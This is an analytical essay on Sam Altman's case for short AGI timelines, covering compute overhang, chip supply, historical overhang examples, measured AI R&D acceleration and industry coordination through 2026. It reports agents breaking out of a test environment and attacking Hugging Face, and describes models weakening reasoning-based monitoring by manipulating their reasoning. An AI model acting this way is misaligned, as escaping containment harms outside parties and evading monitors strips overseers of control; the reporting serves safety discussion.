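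The leading AI developers have less and less room to expand by taking a larger share of the world's computing power, because their use is growing faster than the supply. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple what they use every year, while the world's total triples. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five.

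More recent figures are consistent with this. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Its *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

Once the leading developers have most of the chips, they will have to wait for new ones. For their computing power to keep quadrupling every year, the industry would have to more than double its investment annually, starting from about $1 trillion. Construction also takes time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years, and that Hyperion, a very large data center Meta is building, will take four to five.

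This suggests that the overhang will be smallest some years from now, perhaps around 2030, if developers keep expanding until then. Developers who built AGI in 2027 could still enlarge their runs quickly, while those who built it in the early 2030s might have to wait for new factories. A long halt after that would let the overhang build up again. Altman's premise is therefore a better argument against a decade-long pause than for reaching AGI as soon as possible.

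### Altman's plan to make more chips

In early 2024 the press reported that Altman wanted to raise as much as $7 trillion to expand chip production. Obsolete argued that this undercut OpenAI's safety case, because if early AGI is safer when chips are scarce, its developers should not want a much larger supply. Obsolete's writer later said the criticism had held up, since OpenAI secured computing deals worth up to $1.5 trillion in 2025.

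One of several defenses offered in discussion of the article was that speeding up the whole field makes takeoff slower, because the world will be full of capable AI before AGI arrives. The first AGI would then find fewer weaknesses to exploit and fewer easy inventions to make. A critic replied that speeding up everything wouldn't slow takeoff. If a century of progress happened overnight, AGI would appear in a day, and if everyone slept for 20 years and then carried on, takeoff would be as fast as before. Takeoff slows only if something scarce holds it back, and most people who accept Altman's argument think the scarce resource is chips. The commenter who had offered the defense conceded having got "carried away" with the idea.

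A chip engineer made a better case, arguing that idle general-purpose chips around the world are dangerous because a new kind of AI could suddenly use them all. New AI chips go straight into clusters that run today's kind of AI, where developers see any problems as they scale up, and the chips' design makes them poor at running very different systems. This would help if AGI needed a different design, though the critic pointed out that factories can switch to making whatever sells best. But if AGI resembles today's models, the new chips will be well suited to running it.

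The extra chips may also reach the market just when Altman's safety argument requires them to be scarce. Another defender assumed that factories funded at that point would start producing in about five years, and took the plan as a sign that Altman expected AGI at around the same time. The most persuasive excuse is that the expansion would have happened anyway, which clears Altman of much of the blame but does not reduce the overhang.

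### Have halted technologies caught up in a jump?

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for cases in which outside events stopped a technology while the things it depends on kept improving. A true example would show steady growth, an outside interruption, and then a rapid return to the old trend because the inputs had improved. The writer searched a database of 135 records of cost and production and 21 case studies of technical progress, looking at several hundred graphs in all. The writer also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

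The search turned up no good examples. The land speed record came closest. It rose little between 1939, when the war turned industry to other work, and 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, and once a jet-powered car took the record, the record rose rapidly for two years. Even then it didn't quite reach its old trend, and it soon stalled again. Few people had much money at stake in the record, so jet engines may have been adopted later than they would have been in a more valuable field.

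Fiber-optic cables did return to their old trend after a pause, but the pause had a technical cause, since the next generation needed three changes at once. When Prohibition ended in the United States in 1933, brewers and distillers might have caught up with 13 years of improvements in industrial methods. The writer couldn't find good figures on costs, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in price.

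The writer suggests three reasons why such jumps are rare:

- Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Biologists paused experiments that combined DNA from different organisms in 1974, and strict guidelines replaced the pause a year later.
- Investors and talented people leave a field that has stopped, and may be slow to return.
- The inputs may improve more slowly without their main customer. AI accounts for a large part of the demand for advanced chips, so a long halt would probably slow the improvement that is supposed to create the overhang.

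The third reason weakens the sixteenfold illustration, which assumes that chips would improve just as fast if nobody were buying them to train larger models. But a reader told AI Impacts that most technologies depend mainly on research on the technology itself, so a halt leaves nothing to catch up on. AI may depend more on computing power, which will keep getting cheaper. If so, the failure to find overhang in other fields is weaker evidence about AI.

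Warships may be a better comparison, because treaties limited the main powers' navies between the world wars while their industries kept growing. In the LessWrong discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, its writer reported checking the total tonnage of many countries' navies. The American navy seemed to show an overhang in those years, and perhaps the Italian navy did too, but the other great powers' navies did not. Rearmament for a world war could explain much of the American surge, so even this case is weak evidence that a pause in AI would end in a jump.

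## What has happened since 2023: the pace of AI, safety work and coordination

For nearly four years, OpenAI and its rivals have developed AI about as fast as they could, without the kind of halt that might have built up an overhang. The results are a rough test of Altman's case for short timelines.

Altman has changed his mind about how fast takeoff will be. In January 2023 he hoped for a slow takeoff and expected one. Two years later he said a fast takeoff was more possible than he had thought. In June 2025 he wrote in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started", though he still expected people to adapt as it went along. Early in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*, he said it would be "a faster takeoff than I originally thought", which he found "stressful and anxiety-inducing". His reason was that OpenAI's internal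 AI was speeding up its own research.

These statements don't all measure takeoff from the same starting point. In 2023 Altman measured it from the first AGI, but in early 2026 he still called AGI "pretty close". A takeoff that had started by June 2025 therefore started before AGI, as Davidson's does. An earlier starting point ought to make takeoff longer, so Altman's change of mind is larger than it sounds.

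### How fast is AI improving?

In September 2026, OpenAI published figures on its own research. By mid-August, its agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks largely by themselves, were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor, according to *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June the ratio was below one, so it more than tripled in about two and a half months.

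Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described OpenAI's measurement as more than three days of research output for every human day, but OpenAI had measured how long its agents ran, not how much they achieved. People had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and researchers gave agents very little of the high-level planning. Each researcher was also running more experiments than ever, but OpenAI had much more computing power. The company believes it now has an automated "research intern" and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

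METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, tried to measure progress more directly at Anthropic, the OpenAI rival that makes the Claude models. Its staff spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026. METR estimates in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they were between March 2024 and October 2025.

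The main public evidence on the pace of AI is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR thinks Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speedup, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most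 informative, because it might help competitors, so outsiders can't check much of this.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, has estimated how much AI must be helping. If hardware and software used to contribute equally to overall progress, and that progress doubles while hardware improves at its old rate, software must be improving three times as fast. Improving software takes researchers' work and chips for experiments. If those matter equally, the pace of improvement rises with the square root of the work, so tripling the pace on the same chips takes nine times as much work.

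Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, guesses that AI has multiplied researchers' work about tenfold, allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelvefold. This gives Altman's overhang premise some support, because if a tenfold gain in labor only doubles the pace of research, scarce chips are holding it back a good deal. But that conclusion depends partly on the model Cotra chose, and she still warns that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

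### A jump or a steady acceleration?

Developers who hope to learn from each model before the next would find a jump in progress worse than a faster trend. By May 2026 some people suspected that AI progress was accelerating, but Todd thought it was too early to say in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Much of the evidence came from one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which may have had an unusually large training run.

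Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the view that Mythos was a single step up followed by a return to the usual pace, because they stay on the steeper trend. Gradual acceleration therefore fits better than a one-time jump, though this conclusion rests on few models, and the public models alone are still consistent with a jump.

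The speedup may also have started earlier than METR's comparison suggests, because the period METR used as its baseline at Anthropic was probably already a fast one. METR rates models by the length of software task they can complete about half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. *METR Time Horizons* reports that this length used to double every seven months but doubled about every three and a half months among models from 2024 and 2025, which is roughly tenfold growth a year instead of threefold.

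A sudden jump in AI capabilities would now be hard to recognize. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the longest task AI could complete would take a human about 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for its predecessor. But in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that the tests contained so few long tasks that the true figure could have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours. The problem remained in November, when METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities were getting harder to measure.

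Progress that keeps accelerating soon gets far ahead of progress at a constant faster pace. Suppose AGI is six years away at the old speed. At a constant double speed, it would take three years. If the speed doubled again after a year, AGI would take only two, because the first year would bring two years' worth of progress and the second would bring four.

### The case for slower change

Some people, notably the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, see AI as a "normal technology" and expect it to change the world as gradually as the printing press or the internet did, leaving society time to adapt. OpenAI expected AI's abilities to improve rapidly, but in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) it also predicted that daily life would feel "surprisingly constant", because people are slow to change how they live.

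Much of the evidence for METR's estimate comes from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica points out that the estimate may not apply to more complex real-world work. If agents did 80% of a research project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would finish only five times faster. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck.

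Slow adoption by everyone else is less reassuring, because an AI company can put a new model to work on its own research almost at once, while a hospital may need years to reorganize around AI. Takeoff could then be fast inside the companies when the rest of society, which was supposed to use the time to adapt, had barely started adapting.

The researcher Ege Erdil doubts that research will speed up so much. He has argued that limits on computing power and data will hold it back, and that full automation is more likely to take decades than years. If he is right, there are many years left to prepare. But METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration in the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

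### Has safety kept up?

Altman's 2023 text called for safety progress to increase relative to capability progress. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, isn't confident that this is happening. He writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He considers GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI had just released, significantly better aligned than its predecessor, but warns that alignment progress may not stay far enough ahead of progress in general intelligence.

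Pachocki describes two main ways of training AI to behave well. In one, developers reward a model for following written principles. This usually works, but it depends on how well the model generalizes from the situations in its training. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people but ignored the spirit of other rules.

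Developers can also build on examples of good behavior in the text a model first learns from. But later training on very hard goals can teach the model to twist its good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

Since neither method is reliable, OpenAI depends heavily on watching how models reason. Its models work through problems in words before they answer. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish this reasoning, so that training gives the models no direct reason to hide bad intentions in it. Pachocki thinks this safeguard is getting weaker. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without reasoning in words.

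This history supports both sides of the older argument. Researchers could not have invented the method before models reasoned in words, which favors studying real systems over theorizing in advance. But OpenAI released its first such model in 2024, and two years later the method is already becoming less reliable. That fits Yudkowsky's earlier warning that lessons from weaker systems might stop holding for stronger ones.

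Anthropic's chief executive agrees that extra time helps safety more when it comes later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down in 2023 "made little sense", because studying the models of the time to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

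That is almost exactly the fourth premise, but it leads Amodei to call for slowing down now. It also applies only to technical research. Even without advanced models to study, governments could have used earlier years to write laws and work out how to inspect AI companies.

Pachocki's strongest reason for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is defense. AI is becoming superhuman at breaking into computers, and someone will need powerful, aligned AI to secure important systems and stop hostile agents. Kahn calls this circular because it answers dangerous AI with more powerful AI. The argument isn't entirely circular, since a defender may need a strong model if somebody else will build one anyway. But it is much weaker if the leading developers all slow down together, and it requires the defending AI to be aligned, a problem Pachocki says nobody has adequately solved. Pachocki rejects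 racing ahead at all costs and wants developers to combine safety research with a coordinated slowdown.

### Coordination before 2026

Altman also wanted AGI soon because he thought coordination would be easier while developers were few, Western and fairly cautious, and while outsiders could see who had the chips. An obvious objection is that OpenAI partly undermined these advantages by attracting competitors. After it released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google rushed out its own chatbot, and Elon Musk founded xAI the next year.

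OpenAI's leaders suggested in *Governance of superintelligence*, published in May 2023, that developers could agree to limit how much the most advanced AI improves each year. They also proposed an international agency that could inspect the largest projects, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. In November 2025, OpenAI called for the leading labs to share safety principles and find ways to reduce the race between them. It hoped that safety research would help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement.

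By July 2026 there was still no way to enforce a limit on the pace of AI development. That month 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to enforce one. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

### September 2026 and after

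Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the leaders of the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12. Amodei published his essay that morning, and Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each publicly agreed with it. Amodei said he had been convinced by AI's growing role in building its successors and by the attack on Hugging Face.

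Under Amodei's plan, companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that others could verify the companies' promises. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and governments would try to reach a deal with China and other authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

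The rest of the plan immediately ran into trouble. President Trump pushed back, and David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. Amodei conceded that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over Chinese projects, those projects would overtake them.

American competition law was another obstacle. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that rivals could discuss safety, while Altman said OpenAI's safety work did not need to wait for one.

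OpenAI had already slowed down once, under its own standards rather than an agreement with rivals. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. Some work then resumed under tighter controls, and some remained paused. But about a month later, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk, as Kahn reported.

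Releases are a poor guide to the pace of development, because companies can keep training and using models they don't sell. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra for security reasons. It reported that in the following week, the chips assigned to Astra-class models in the workloads it tracked fell by 59.2%, while those assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that total use fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concluded that any discussion of pace also has to cover what companies do with the chips that new controls free up.

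Outsiders need to see more than who has the chips, which Altman had hoped in 2023 would be enough. The clearest signs of acceleration came from Anthropic's unreleased models and confidential data. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in a public report in August 2026 that AI had sped up its progress, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR, which saw the private version of the report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. Evaluators inside the companies can narrow the gap between public and private information, but only if the companies let them publish their findings.

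Defenders of short timelines can still take some encouragement from September. Four rivals could endorse the same plan in a day partly because there were only four of them, and they did so after an alarming incident, much as Hadshar and Lintz had expected. But they started late, and antitrust rules, inspections and a deal with China could all take years to settle. If AI is improving twice as fast as before, it will advance as much in each year of negotiation as it used to in two.

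Nobody can observe how a slower history would have gone. Governments might have used the extra years to build the tools that the July statement asked for. They might also have ignored AI until it frightened them, while more companies joined the race and Chinese developers caught up. Coordination has proved hard on short timelines, but Altman assumed that longer timelines would make it even harder.
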